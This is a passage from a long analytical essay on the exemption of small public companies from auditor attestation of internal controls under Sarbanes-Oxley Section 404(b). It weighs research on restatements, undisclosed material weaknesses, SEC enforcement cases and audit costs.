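Exempt companies compare less favourably when all restatements are counted, including immaterial ones. GAO found that they restated at a higher rate than non-exempt companies in every year from 2006 to 2011. The difference was modest, since exempt companies made up almost 64% of the companies that restated and 60% of all companies. They accounted for 62% of restatements in 2023, according to Audit Analytics figures cited by GAO, while SEC officials put their share of all filers at 49%.

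These figures don't measure how often accounts are misstated, because a company restates only after somebody finds the error. Suppose 6 of every 100 exempt companies publish materially wrong accounts and half of them discover it, while 4 of every 100 companies with an attestation do so and three-quarters discover it. Both groups would have a restatement rate of 3%, even though exempt companies published wrong accounts 50% more often. SEC officials told GAO in 2013 that the likelihood and timing of detection could differ between the two groups. Small companies also have fewer analysts and journalists reading their accounts.

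Companies can restate their accounts long after first publishing them. In its 2019 analysis, the SEC found that 1.7% of non-accelerated filers had restated their 2016 accounts. When it updated the data for its 2020 rule, the figure had risen to 2.4%.

Equal restatement rates therefore do not show that exempt companies' accounts are equally reliable, nor do they support the idea that those accounts are full of errors that an attestation would have prevented. The rates may be equal partly because many exempt companies have little revenue. The SEC found that accelerated filers with less than $100 million of revenue restated because of revenue errors 40% as often as those with more.

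### Admissions that come too late

GAO more recently examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. It found that 41 of the 56 exempt companies (73%) cited both ineffective ICFR and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 other companies (59%). This difference does not necessarily mean that exempt companies are more forthcoming.

The difference could easily be due to chance in a sample this small, and GAO says its results cannot be generalised to other companies. A more basic problem is that GAO counted what companies admitted when they restated, rather than what they had told investors beforehand.

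Suppose the freezer maker reports effective ICFR for 2024. In 2026 it learns about the distributors' returns, restates its 2024 sales and announces that it had a material weakness, too late to benefit an investor who bought shares in 2025. The company would count as one that cited a weakness in a sample like GAO's, but as one that failed to report a weakness under Rice and Weber's method, because its original report said that ICFR was effective.

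Admitting a weakness is also much easier once the error is public, because a company that still called its controls effective would have to explain why they didn't prevent or catch it.

The raw rates can also rise when companies admit weaknesses late. In 2021, new regulatory guidance led to a wave of restatements by special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that raise money from the public to buy a private business. Exempt companies made 77% of all restatements that year, and SPACs made 60% of those. Audit Analytics found that accounting for debt and warrants, the subject of the SPAC restatements, had become the most common accounting problem in adverse management reports. Many of these companies were probably disclosing a weakness that the guidance had just exposed.

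### Predicting which companies are silent

Restatements don't reveal weaknesses that caused no error, or caused one that nobody found. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, also tried to estimate these hidden weaknesses. They studied exempt companies from 2007 to 2014 (5,302 of them, according to the law blog freewritings.law).

According to the SEC, companies with ineffective ICFR tend to share characteristics such as being young, being unprofitable and having few large institutions among their shareholders. The researchers used such characteristics to predict how many exempt companies had ineffective ICFR, then compared that number with how many reported it. They suspected a company of misreporting if it had these characteristics but reported effective ICFR.

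They then looked at how companies' reports changed once the companies grew too large for the exemption and an auditor had to attest. They used this to estimate how many suspected misreporters would report a weakness if an auditor had to attest to their controls.

By one estimate, 9.3% of exempt companies wrongly reported effective ICFR, and 38.1% of these would have reported correctly with an auditor's attestation. The exemption therefore accounts for unreported weaknesses at about 3.5% of exempt companies. The other 5.8% would have wrongly reported effective ICFR even with an attestation.

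These numbers allow a rough estimate of the conditional rate. Suppose 40 of every 100 exempt companies report a weakness, as in the SEC's data, and another 9.3 have one but don't report it. Then 40 of the 49.3 companies with a weakness disclose it, or 81%. With an attestation, 3.5 more would disclose, raising the rate to 88%. The SEC treats the 9.3% as a share of all exempt companies, but in the blog it is a share of only those that reported effective ICFR. In that case, about 5.6 of every 100 companies have an unreported weakness, and the conditional rate is already 88% without an attestation. Both calculations are approximate because they combine an estimate for 2007 to 2014 with disclosure rates from slightly later.

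The 9.3% estimate depends on how well the researchers can recognise a company with control weaknesses from the outside. They may wrongly suspect a young company with steady losses that has an excellent controller, and they may miss a serious weakness at an older, profitable one.

Fewer than two in five of the suspect companies would report a weakness with an attestation, and there are several possible explanations. Auditors may have missed the weaknesses at the rest, as they often do. Some companies may have fixed their controls before the auditor arrived. Or the model may have been wrong about many of the suspects, and their ICFR was effective. In that case, the true share of companies with unreported weaknesses is below 9.3%. This objection applies less to the 3.5% estimate, which is based on how companies' reports changed when an auditor became involved.

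### What the silence cost

Ge and colleagues also estimated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They compared this saving with two costs of misreporting: $719 million in lower operating performance, because companies did not fix weaknesses they had not disclosed, and a $935 million decline in market value that was delayed because investors did not know about the weaknesses.

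The $719 million and the $935 million measure different kinds of harm, so adding them doesn't show that the exemption cost $1.65 billion to save $388 million.

The $719 million is an estimate of the money that companies failed to earn. For instance, a company that doesn't know how much old stock it has may order too much of the wrong thing. The researchers based the estimate on how much exempt companies improved after disclosing and fixing a weakness, compared with suspected misreporters that disclosed nothing.

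The $935 million is a delayed fall in share prices. Suppose a share trades at $10 but would be worth $8 if investors knew about the weakness. If someone sells at $10 and the weakness then emerges, the buyer loses the $2 that the seller would otherwise have lost. This is unfair to the buyer, and false prices can direct investment to the wrong companies, but shareholders as a group have not lost an extra $2.

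The same harm may also be counted twice. The share may be worth only $8 partly because investors expect poor controls to reduce the company's future earnings, and some of those lost earnings could already be in the $719 million.

Comparing the $719 million with the $388 million makes more sense, and on these figures the exemption still cost more than it saved. Both figures are uncertain. The savings include only audit fees, not the time a company's own staff would have spent on an attestation. And companies that disclose and fix their weaknesses may have better managers, who would have improved the business anyway. In that case, the $719 million includes some effects of poor management as well as those of undisclosed weaknesses.

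Shareholders of every exempt company received the savings, but only shareholders of the misreporting companies bore the cost, and they could not easily tell which companies those were. The $388 million saving averages about $73,000 per company across 5,302 companies for the whole period. If about 490 companies misreported, the $719 million cost averages roughly $1.5 million for each of them.

### Evidence that management finds as much

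The main contrary evidence comes from Kinney and Shepardson's *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?* (2011). They used a natural experiment, in which the law rather than the researchers grouped the companies. Between 2003 and 2008, small public companies became subject to different combinations of disclosure rules and audits at different times, so they could observe what happened when each requirement began.

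The share of small companies disclosing a material weakness rose substantially when they obtained their first attestation, but it rose by a similar amount among exempt companies when they filed their first management reports, which had no attestation. Audit fees more than doubled with the first attestations in 2004 and stayed high, while fees at exempt companies grew by about 10% a year. Kinney and Shepardson concluded that for small companies, a management report and an ordinary audit of the accounts may be a cost-effective alternative to an attestation.

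These findings seriously challenge the view that only an outsider will find weaknesses. Much of the benefit may come from requiring somebody to look for them and publish a conclusion. The findings also suggest that companies could disclose many weaknesses without any management report, just by analysing what caused their known accounting mistakes.

However, disclosures can rise by similar amounts even when conditional rates differ. If 45 of 100 exempt companies have a weakness and disclosures rise by 15, a third of those with a weakness have disclosed it. If only 25 of 100 companies with an attestation have a weakness and disclosures rise by the same 15, more than half have disclosed it. Timing may also have encouraged exempt companies to disclose. When they filed their first management reports, the SEC had only postponed their attestations, so a manager who expected an auditor to test the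 controls in a year or two had a good reason to disclose a weakness first. The permanent exemption of 2010 removed that reason for most of these companies.

Jenny McCallen, Roy Schmardebeck, Jonathan Shipman and Robert Whited studied a longer period, 2004 to 2015, and summarised their results on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They compared companies on either side of the $75 million line, with public floats from $25 million to $125 million. A company with a float of $80 million should be much like one with $70 million, except that it usually needs an attestation. Differences between the two groups are therefore more likely to come from the attestation than from size.

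Exempt companies near the threshold were somewhat more likely to disclose control problems than those with an attestation. The researchers tested whether these disclosures predicted later restatements and found no evidence that exempt companies' disclosures were less informative. They also did not find that an attestation made the accounts more reliable, measured by either restatements or unusual accounting adjustments.

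The result about prediction is also relevant to companies that disclosed no weaknesses. If many exempt companies with weak controls reported effective ICFR, some would restate, and the difference in restatement rates between companies that disclosed a problem and companies that didn't would shrink. The researchers saw no sign of this. But restatements are rare, so a study can easily miss a small difference in how often they occur. The comparison would also be less reliable if some companies deliberately kept their public float below the exemption threshold, since they might differ from companies that let it grow.

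The SEC describes a study by Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson, which found that among companies worth less than $150 million, those with an attestation had more material misstatements from 2007 to 2013. The SEC notes that the quality of control audits seems to have dropped for a time after 2007, so the result may reflect poor attestations more than the value of good ones. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2024) found no decline in the quality of controls or accounts at companies below the revenue limit that the SEC introduced in 2020.

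### How much of the claim survives

Exempt companies disclose weaknesses at a raw rate several times that of other companies. Those just below the $75 million line still disclose somewhat more than non-exempt companies just above it. The evidence on misstatements covers only restatements, and emerging growth companies restate more, so it does not show that the two groups misstate their accounts equally often.

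It is still plausible that some exempt companies report effective ICFR when they have a material weakness, and that an attestation would get some of them to disclose it. The best available estimate is about 3.5 of every 100 exempt companies. The estimate depends on a model, and nobody has confirmed it by testing the controls of a random sample of exempt companies.

An effect of that size is compatible with the studies that found no benefit. If one in ten of those 3.5 companies later restated, the restatement rate would rise by about a third of a percentage point, an increase that could easily go undetected in a study of companies near the $75 million threshold.

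Exempt companies can report weaknesses more often even if some of them hide weaknesses, because attestation affects the raw rate in two opposite ways. It exposes some hidden weaknesses, but it also pushes companies to fix the ones they have already disclosed. Ge and colleagues found that 62.5% of companies that had reported a material weakness while exempt fixed it when they became subject to attestation. If 40 of 100 exempt companies report a weakness and all 100 then need an attestation, 25 of the 40 would fix theirs and about 3.5 others would disclose one for the first time. The raw rate would fall from 40% to less than 20%, even though fewer companies were hiding a weakness.

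## Why unverified self-assessments underreport control failures

A management report can omit a material weakness because nobody at the company found it, because management found it but classified it as a lesser deficiency, or because management knew it was material and did not disclose it. Investors read the same favourable conclusion in all three cases, but getting the weakness reported would have required something different in each.

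Suppose the exempt companies in one industry have 100 material weaknesses among them at year-end. Managers find 60, grade 45 of those as material and disclose 40. The conditional disclosure rate, here the share of real weaknesses that investors learn about, is the product of three probabilities:

P(found) × P(graded material, if found) × P(disclosed, if graded material)

= 60/100 × 45/60 × 40/45 = 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.89 = 0.40

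Of the 60 weaknesses not disclosed to investors, managers missed 40, mistakenly rated 15 as less severe than they were, and concealed 5 by signing statements they knew to be false.

The table shows what happens when one of the probabilities changes. The last row changes two.

| Change | Found | Graded material | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| A better process finds 80 weaknesses | 80 | 60 | 53 |
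| A second opinion raises the share graded material to 90% | 60 | 54 | 48 |
| A penalty ends all concealment | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| The same penalty also makes managers search less | 52 | 39 | 39 |

Someone giving a second opinion, such as a consultant or an audit committee member, reviews only the deficiencies management has already found. That person can correct a severity rating but can't rate a weakness management missed. An auditor giving an attestation can affect every step of the assessment by testing controls, judging severity independently and publishing the result.

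A penalty for concealing known weaknesses applies only to managers who know about them, so it gives other managers a reason not to look too hard. In the last row of this example, a small drop in searching leaves investors worse informed than they were without the penalty.

### Weaknesses that nobody finds

Many companies have too few accountants, or accountants who don't know enough. *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) examines 261 companies that disclosed a material weakness between August 2002 and November 2004, before the Section 404 reports began. Ge and McVay counted 493 separate deficiencies and read managers' explanations of them. Most of the deficiencies resulted from inadequate accounting resources, and managers often cited a lack of qualified staff. The companies also tended to be smaller, less profitable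 and more complex than others.

Ge and McVay could study only weaknesses that managers had found and disclosed. But the lack of skill that causes a weakness often keeps managers from finding it. If the freezer maker's controller doesn't know the accounting rule for goods that customers may return, he will record those sales wrongly and have no reason to test whether anyone is applying the rule.

Shallow testing, such as the freezer maker's reliance on daily contact and a form, has the same effect even where the staff are skilled. Some managers do even less. Two of the four companies the SEC fined in January 2019 had not completed their evaluations for two years in a row.

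Larger companies miss weaknesses too. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compared 56 companies that disclosed material weaknesses for 2004 only in an amended report with 344 that disclosed theirs in the original report. The late reporters tended to be larger and were more likely to use one of the four biggest audit firms. They were also more likely to have restated their accounts, which suggests that finding an accounting error often led people to the weakness. These companies' auditors had also reported on controls, so a lack of accountants can't fully explain why weaknesses were missed.

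### Weaknesses that management grades too low

Once managers have found a control deficiency, they must decide whether it makes a material misstatement "reasonably possible", which would make it a material weakness. Under the SEC's guidance, this means more than a remote chance, but it can be less than a likely one. That leaves managers wide discretion, and they usually prefer to classify the problem as a lesser deficiency, because they then report it only to the audit committee and the auditor instead of disclosing it publicly.

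Magnum Hunter Resources, a Texas oil company, shows how much a company's assessment of its controls can differ from their actual condition. Its revenue grew from $6 million in 2009 to more than $100 million in 2011, largely through acquisitions, and its accountants could not keep up. In November 2011 they stopped closing the books monthly. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ronald D. Ormand* (2016), the chief accounting officer signed off on one quarterly report five days after the company filed it.

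A consultant the company had hired to test its controls wrote in February 2012 that "the potential for error in such a compressed work environment presents substantial risk". In his report, he then classed the staff shortage as a significant deficiency, one step below a material weakness, without explaining how a substantial risk could fall short of a reasonable possibility. The chief financial officer and chief accounting officer accepted this classification, and the company reported effective ICFR.

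Both executives also relied on the fact that nobody had found a material error in the accounts. This is the wrong test, because severity depends on the errors the faulty control could allow. The mistake is attractive to managers because it always lowers the severity grade and lets them cite a fact (no material error was found) instead of making a judgement.

The outside auditor's review did not help at Magnum Hunter. The auditor wrote that there was "not adequate internal control over financial reporting", yet he too called the problem a significant deficiency, partly because his audit had found no material errors. He also noted that the company had hired more accountants and that the existing ones were competent but overworked. He approved a clean opinion on the controls.

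The executives, the consultant and the auditor settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2016) announced that the company had agreed to pay $250,000, subject to approval by a bankruptcy court. The chief financial officer agreed to pay $25,000 and the consultant $15,000. The SEC barred the other two men from practising before it as accountants but allowed them to apply for reinstatement after a year.

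The SEC said that these people had misapplied the standard but did not say that they had done so on purpose, and we can't tell from the case whether they wanted the lower grade or misunderstood the rule. Psychologists call the first possibility motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely reach the conclusion that suits them because they demand less evidence for it. The gap that Bedard and Graham found between companies' ratings and their auditors' is consistent with motivated reasoning but does not prove it.

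### Weaknesses that management conceals

Some managers know that a weakness is serious and don't disclose it. QSGI, a Florida seller of computer equipment, tried to introduce new controls at its Minnesota operation in 2008 and largely failed. Sales and warehouse staff often took items out of stock without recording it, and when they did fill in the paperwork, the accountants often failed to process it. The SEC (2014) alleged that the chief executive and chief financial officer withheld this from the company's auditors while certifying that they had disclosed every significant deficiency.

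The executives allegedly wanted the company to be able to borrow more. They had it record some stock and customers' debts up to a week early, which raised the amount it could borrow from its main creditor. Disclosing poor stock controls would have given that creditor reason to question the stock figures. The chief financial officer settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid $23,000 and accepted a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The chief executive did not settle at that time, so the SEC took its case against him to a separate hearing.

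Disclosing a control failure is expensive partly because of lenders, but also because investors may sell their shares. Ge and colleagues estimated a delayed fall in market value, which implies that managers who disclosed the failures would have seen some of that fall sooner. An executive who owns 100,000 shares loses $200,000 if the price drops by $2.

Pay linked to the share price gives executives a reason to hide a control weakness, but also a reason to repair the controls early so that there is nothing to hide. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how soon they can sell their shares.

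Rice and Weber, who described their results for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found evidence that these pressures change what companies report. Only 32.4% of the restating companies they studied had reported a material weakness during the misstated period, and the share fell over time. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise outside capital or paid their auditors more for non-audit services. Companies that had recently changed their managers or auditors were more likely to report one; a new chief financial officer, for example, can attribute the weakness to a predecessor.

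Auditors had examined the internal control reports that Rice and Weber studied. Managers at exempt companies face the same lenders and investors without an auditor's attestation that could contradict them, so it is reasonable to expect at least as much underreporting at those companies, though the study does not test this.

### What happened to companies that had disclosed early

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found that when a company's accounts later proved wrong, managers who had disclosed a control weakness tended to fare worse than those who had hidden one. This suggests that the law does not reliably punish concealment.

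The study examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Before restating, 134 had reported a material weakness and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 acknowledged a weakness once they restated. The study compared how often each group faced an SEC enforcement action or a class action lawsuit, replaced its chief executive or chief financial officer within a year, or changed its auditor. It adjusted for the size and length of the misstatement and for how much the share price had reacted.

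Silence brought no extra penalty on any of the four measures. The companies that had given a warning generally did worse, by margins that the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* sets out:

| Outcome after a restatement | How much more likely if the company had disclosed a weakness beforehand |
|---|---|
| Change of chief executive or chief financial officer | 15 to 26% |
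| Change of auditor | 6 to 9% |
| Class action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% (weaker evidence) |

The pattern held even among companies with evidence of intentional misstatement, where one would most expect the SEC to punish a false report on controls.

The researchers' explanation is that disclosing a control failure deprives executives of a defence. If the freezer maker announces in March that its billing controls are faulty and restates its sales two years later, its executives can't claim they didn't know about the problem. A plaintiff's lawyer or an SEC investigator can use the announcement to show what they knew and when. If they had reported effective ICFR, they could say they had assessed the controls in good faith and missed something, and that would be hard to disprove.

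The harsher treatment of companies that disclosed early may have other explanations. Those companies may have had more obvious or more widespread problems than the researchers could adjust for. A board may also forgive one piece of bad news but dismiss the chief financial officer after the second. And 211 of the silent companies never acknowledged a weakness, so some may have had nothing to disclose. These possibilities weaken the claim that disclosure caused the harsher treatment, but they do less to support the idea that silence was risky, since the study found no sign of a penalty for it.

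The study also leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness, repaired it and never had to restate. A manager deciding whether to disclose can't know whether the company will have to restate. Suppose an unrepaired weakness has a 10% chance of leading to a restatement and a repaired one has a 4% chance. Suppose that after a restatement, the manager loses their job 40% of the time if the company had not disclosed the weakness and 50% if it had.

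A manager who neither discloses nor repairs a control failure has a 4% chance of losing the job because of a restatement. Disclosing and repairing the failure cuts that chance to 2%, even though the penalty after a restatement is harsher. Repairing it without disclosing it cuts the chance to 1.6% and also avoids the immediate fall in the share price.

Managers therefore have an incentive to fix weaknesses without disclosing them. This does investors little harm if the repair is complete before year-end, and the management report may then lawfully omit the weakness. If the repair will take until the following summer, the company must disclose the weakness, but this is also when the manager has the most to lose by disclosing it.

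Disclosing control weaknesses early also does not spare a company when it later restates its accounts. *Investor reactions to restatements conditional on disclosure of internal control weaknesses* found negative abnormal returns, meaning that shares did worse than otherwise expected, in the three days around the restatement at companies that had disclosed their weaknesses beforehand.

The four companies that settled with the SEC in January 2019 had also disclosed their weaknesses. Digital Turbine had reported material weaknesses seven years in a row and paid $100,000. CytoDyn had published nearly the same description of its weaknesses for nine years and paid $35,000. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Announces Enforcement Cases on Public Company Internal Controls* (2019) points out that the SEC did not charge any of the four with making a false statement. The SEC was right that disclosure should not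 excuse a company from repairing its controls. But it could identify these companies from their own filings, and a company with equally bad controls that reported them as effective would not have stood out.

### Why investors can't simply assume the worst

According to a well-known argument in economics, companies should not be able to hide weak controls by staying silent. Suppose three companies have each assessed their controls, and investors would value a share at $12 if they knew the controls were strong, $10 if they were middling and $8 if they were weak. If nobody publishes the results, every share trades at the average, $10. The strong company gains by publishing. Once it does, investors value the two silent companies at $9 each, so the middling company gains by publishing too. The last silent company must be the weak one, and its shares fall to $8. Economists call this process unravelling,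 and it requires no law because investors treat silence as bad news, which gives every company with better results a reason to publish them.

The argument assumes that investors know every company has the information, and that a company with good results can prove them. Neither assumption holds for an unaudited assessment of controls. A company with weak controls can claim that its ICFR is effective as easily as a company with strong controls can. Even when a favourable report is honest, investors cannot tell whether the company looked carefully and found no problems or hardly looked.

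Suppose 40 of 100 exempt companies have a material weakness, and half of the companies with a weakness and half of those without one search carefully. The companies that do find 20 weaknesses. If they disclose all of them, the other 80 companies report effective ICFR, and 20 of those reports, or one in four, are wrong. Investors who know these proportions will trust all 80 reports somewhat less.

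Now suppose 10 of the companies that found a weakness decide to hide it. There are then 90 favourable reports, of which 30 are wrong. Investors can't distinguish these 10 companies from the 20 that have a weakness but never searched or the 60 that have none, so they treat each as having a one-in-three chance of a weakness. They therefore overvalue the companies that are hiding one and undervalue the 30 that searched and found nothing.

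If investors could see which companies had searched for control failures, those concealing failures would be easier to suspect. Among the 50 searchers, 40 would report effective ICFR and only 10 of those would be lying. Investors would have no reason to believe the 50 that had not searched, which would give those companies a reason to start. But SEC rules let a company keep its evidence in its own files, and a statement that management carried out an assessment reveals little about how thorough it was. Unravelling would require someone to confirm that the search took place and that its result was what management claimed, which is much of what an attestation provides.

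### Lack of capacity or lack of candour

The 40 disclosed weaknesses in the first example could result from different failures. In one industry, managers might find only 40 of the 100 weaknesses, grade them all correctly and disclose every one. In another, they might find 90, grade 80 as material and disclose half of those. The conditional disclosure rate is 40% in both, but the first industry needs accountants who can find the weaknesses managers miss, while the second mainly needs investigators who can uncover the ones managers withhold.

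Many exempt companies report weaknesses year after year, which suggests that they lack the resources to fix them more than the willingness to disclose them. According to the SEC's May 2026 proposal, an average of 41.8% of non-accelerated filers reported ineffective ICFR each year from 2021 to 2024, compared with 15.7% of accelerated filers and 5.2% of large accelerated filers. Of the non-accelerated filers that reported ineffective ICFR in 2024, 69.1% had done so for four consecutive years. Managers determined to hide bad news would be unlikely to report it every year, but a company that can't afford another accountant has little choice but to keep reporting weaknesses.

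However, this evidence covers only companies that disclosed control failures, and the suspicion is about those that did not. A manager can also disclose a staff shortage, which any reader of the accounts might guess, but not mention something more embarrassing. And an admission is probably easier to repeat than to make the first time.

Rice and Weber's results suggest that incentives contribute to underreporting, since a company's need for capital should not affect what it reports if managers simply disclose what they find. But companies that need capital are often growing fast, which can overwork their accountants. Magnum Hunter, for example, fell behind on its books while it was buying other companies. Rice and Weber partly address this problem by analyzing detection and disclosure separately. They also found that reporting was more common when auditors put in more effort, as one would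 expect if some weaknesses had gone unfound. Larger companies were less likely to report weaknesses, although they can usually afford more accountants. This suggests that a shortage of accounting staff is not the only cause, but weaknesses can also be harder to find in a large company.

Properly separating the two explanations requires knowing what managers knew when they signed. An outsider could test the controls at a random sample of exempt companies that had reported effective ICFR, then read their files. A weakness missing from the files would suggest that the company lacked the capacity to find it. One recorded there with a low severity rating would suggest an error of judgement, and one that managers had recognised as material would suggest concealment.

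SEC investigations have found three kinds of failure: evaluations that companies never finished, a grade that didn't match its own description, and executives who allegedly withheld what they knew. But investigators choose cases because they suspect misconduct, so the cases can't show how common each failure is. Concealment is also more likely than an honest oversight to lead to a case, because of the sums of money involved.

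### Fixed or merely unreported

The other explanation is that companies with an attestation disclose fewer weaknesses because the auditor gets them fixed. The SEC accepts that this happens. A company that finds and repairs a weakness within the same year may not report it, so the rates of 15.7% and 5.2% may understate how many weaknesses would exist without the auditor. Managers may also strengthen controls before anyone finds a weakness because they know an auditor will examine them.

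Companies whose controls are audited may report fewer weaknesses because they repair them. Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) found that favourable reports were more often followed by restatements when they had no auditor attestation. Repair can't explain that difference, but it could arise if companies exempt from attestation had more weaknesses.

More recent restatement rates are closer together. Excluding emerging growth companies, an average of 5.4% of non-accelerated filers and 4.8% of accelerated filers had to correct a material error in a given year's accounts from 2021 to 2023. As in earlier years, exempt companies' low revenue may mask a larger gap.

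The most useful evidence comes from companies that lose their exemption from auditor attestation. Among these companies, Ge and colleagues found both repairs of control weaknesses and first-time disclosures of them. Attestation therefore reveals undisclosed weaknesses as well as getting known ones fixed. The disclosures do not show whether managers had concealed a weakness or had not known about it, because an auditor's tests would expose it in either case.

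## What exemption saves and what it costs

Few companies know exactly what they pay for an auditor attestation, because the auditor examines the controls and the accounts together and charges one fee. Researchers estimate the cost by measuring how a company's total audit fee changes when it loses its exemption, or by comparing companies above and below a size limit.

### The rise in audit fees

GAO followed 98 companies that lost their exemption, using audit fees from 2019 to 2023. In the year of the change, their fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. The median increase was $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies had their auditor look at the controls early, and $47,000 the year after. These medians can't be added to get a total, because each may come from a different company, but they suggest that some of the cost falls outside the year of the change.

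Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because companies usually lose the exemption by growing, and larger companies pay more for an audit whether or not they are exempt. To account for this, a second GAO analysis, of 96 companies, adjusted for revenue and found that non-exempt companies paid 19% more. But revenue is an imperfect measure of growth. If the freezer maker bought a Canadian competitor in the year it lost its exemption, its auditor would have a second set of accounts to check, and GAO's method might attribute some of that work to the attestation. GAO also warns that neither result can be generalised beyond its small sample.

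Other estimates vary widely. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017), whom the SEC cites, put the increase in audit fees at 8.8%, or about $100,000 a year. The SEC gives Ge and colleagues' estimate as $73,165 a year. Multiplying that figure by 5,302 gives their total saving of $388 million, so the 5,302 are probably yearly observations rather than separate companies.

The audit fee also excludes the time a company's own staff spend finding documents and answering the auditor's questions. A representative of one exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing the exemption would double its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs, some of them one-time. The SEC expected its 2020 widening of the exemption to save each affected company about $210,000 a year, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC's Carve-Out from SOX 404(b) for Low-Revenue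 Companies* (2020).

Gaining the exemption may save one company less than losing it costs another. The garden-centre chain has already paid consultants to document its controls, and it can't recover that money. Its auditor must still consider the controls when auditing the accounts, and may choose to test some of them. The audit firm RSM US (2026) questioned how directly ending the requirement would lead to savings. Audit firms earn money from attestations, but the point is reasonable.

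### Why small companies feel the cost more

The cost of compliance rises with a company's size, but much more slowly than its revenue. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites, companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance. Those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Spending $1.2 million would take 0.06% of revenue at a company with $2 billion, while spending $1.8 million would take less than 0.01% at one with $20 billion. These figures include the cost of management's own assessment, which exempt companies must also pay for.

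Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared small companies that needed an attestation with exempt companies of similar size. According to the SEC, Iliev found significantly higher audit costs and lower share returns at the non-exempt companies. The lower returns suggest that investors thought the requirement cost these companies more than it was worth to shareholders. But much of the research on attestation comes from the first years of Section 404, when auditors and companies were new to it. The SEC doubts that such results still predict costs or benefits well.

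The SEC also cites Ivy Zhang (2007), who studied how share prices reacted when the SEC postponed the requirement. Companies received extensions of different lengths because their fiscal years ended on different dates. Among non-accelerated filers, whose median market value was $22 million, those with longer extensions gained 1.3% in value relative to those with shorter ones. Among accelerated filers, with a median value of $509 million, Zhang found no significant difference.

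For the median non-accelerated filer, 1.3% of company value is about $286,000. The same sum would be less than 0.06% of the median accelerated filer's value, far too little to notice in its share price. Zhang's result therefore shows only that attestation cost the larger companies little relative to their value, not that its benefits exceeded its cost.

### Staying below the limit

A size limit gives companies just below it a reason not to grow. Suppose a company has a public float of $74 million and wants $10 million for a new factory. If it sells shares to outside investors, its float will exceed $75 million and it may need an attestation. If it borrows the money, it stays exempt, but it has to pay interest and will be able to borrow less in a bad year. It might instead postpone the factory.

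If many companies do this, an unusually large number will have a public float just under the limit, a pattern economists call bunching. The SEC cites Iliev and *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) as evidence of bunching after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Dhammika Dharmapala (2022) found bunching below $75 million from 2003 to 2009 but almost none from 2010 to 2015. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) studied a longer period, 1992 to 2018, and found bunching at three public float limits. Companies had stayed under the limits mainly by using debt in place of shares.

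Companies that stay small to remain under the limit presumably expect attestation and the other duties above it to cost them more than staying small does. The audit fee may not be their only reason, since an executive may also fear what an auditor would find. Either way, if a company decides not to build a factory so that it can stay under the limit, the lost investment is a cost of the limit that studies of audit fees can't measure.

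Bunching also weakens comparisons of companies on either side of a limit, because companies that stayed small on purpose may differ from the others in their plans, debts and perhaps controls.

The proposed $2 billion limit might also lead to bunching. A company would need an attestation only after two consecutive years at or above the limit, so one with a float of $2.1 billion this year could stay exempt by dropping just below $2 billion next year. The SEC acknowledges that bunching would exempt more companies than it has estimated. Companies should be less tempted to do this than at $75 million, because the saving is small for a company worth $2 billion. However, staying below the limit would also bring longer deadlines and lighter disclosure.

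### What happened after the 2020 exemption

The 2020 rule made a better experiment possible because it removed the attestation requirement from companies that already had an attestation. McCallen and colleagues compared companies with revenue under $100 million, which became exempt, with companies just over that threshold, which did not. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. If the share of companies reporting a material weakness rose from 10% to 13% in the newly exempt group and from 8% to 10% in the other group, the estimated effect of the exemption would be an increase of one percentage point. The other two points would be a trend that both groups shared.

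They found no evidence that material weaknesses or misstatements had increased at the exempt companies relative to the others. They also found no increase in abnormal accruals. Accruals are amounts a company records before or after the cash moves, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for yet. Unusual levels can indicate manipulation or error.

The result about weaknesses is less reassuring than it sounds, because the exemption changed how people looked for weaknesses as well as the controls themselves. Before 2020, the auditor tested the controls at these companies, and management's report reflected what the auditor had found. In the SEC's data for 2021 to 2024, management and the auditor disagreed about ICFR in only two instances. After the exemption, management reported alone. The table shows how control quality could decline without changing the reported rate of weaknesses.

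| Per 100 newly exempt companies | Before exemption | After exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Have a material weakness | 15 | 20 |
| Conditional disclosure rate | 80% | 60% |
| Report a material weakness | 12 | 12 |

In this invented example, five more companies have a material weakness, but a researcher who counts only reported weaknesses would find no change. A better comparison group would not solve the problem, because auditors still test controls at the companies in that group.

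Unaudited reports can therefore measure the quality of controls only if managers find and disclose the same share of weaknesses with or without an auditor, which is part of what the study would need to establish. The reports are still some evidence against a large decline in quality. If companies had stopped maintaining their controls, some of the resulting weaknesses would have been obvious, such as an unfilled job in the accounts department, and managers tend to report weaknesses of that kind.

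Misstatements are a better test because they can harm investors whether or not management admits a weakness. But an auditor who tests fewer controls may also find fewer misstatements, and misstatements are already rare. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 5,300 annual reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the annual rate from 3% to 4%. The 2020 rule exempted several hundred companies, so several years of data might not be enough.

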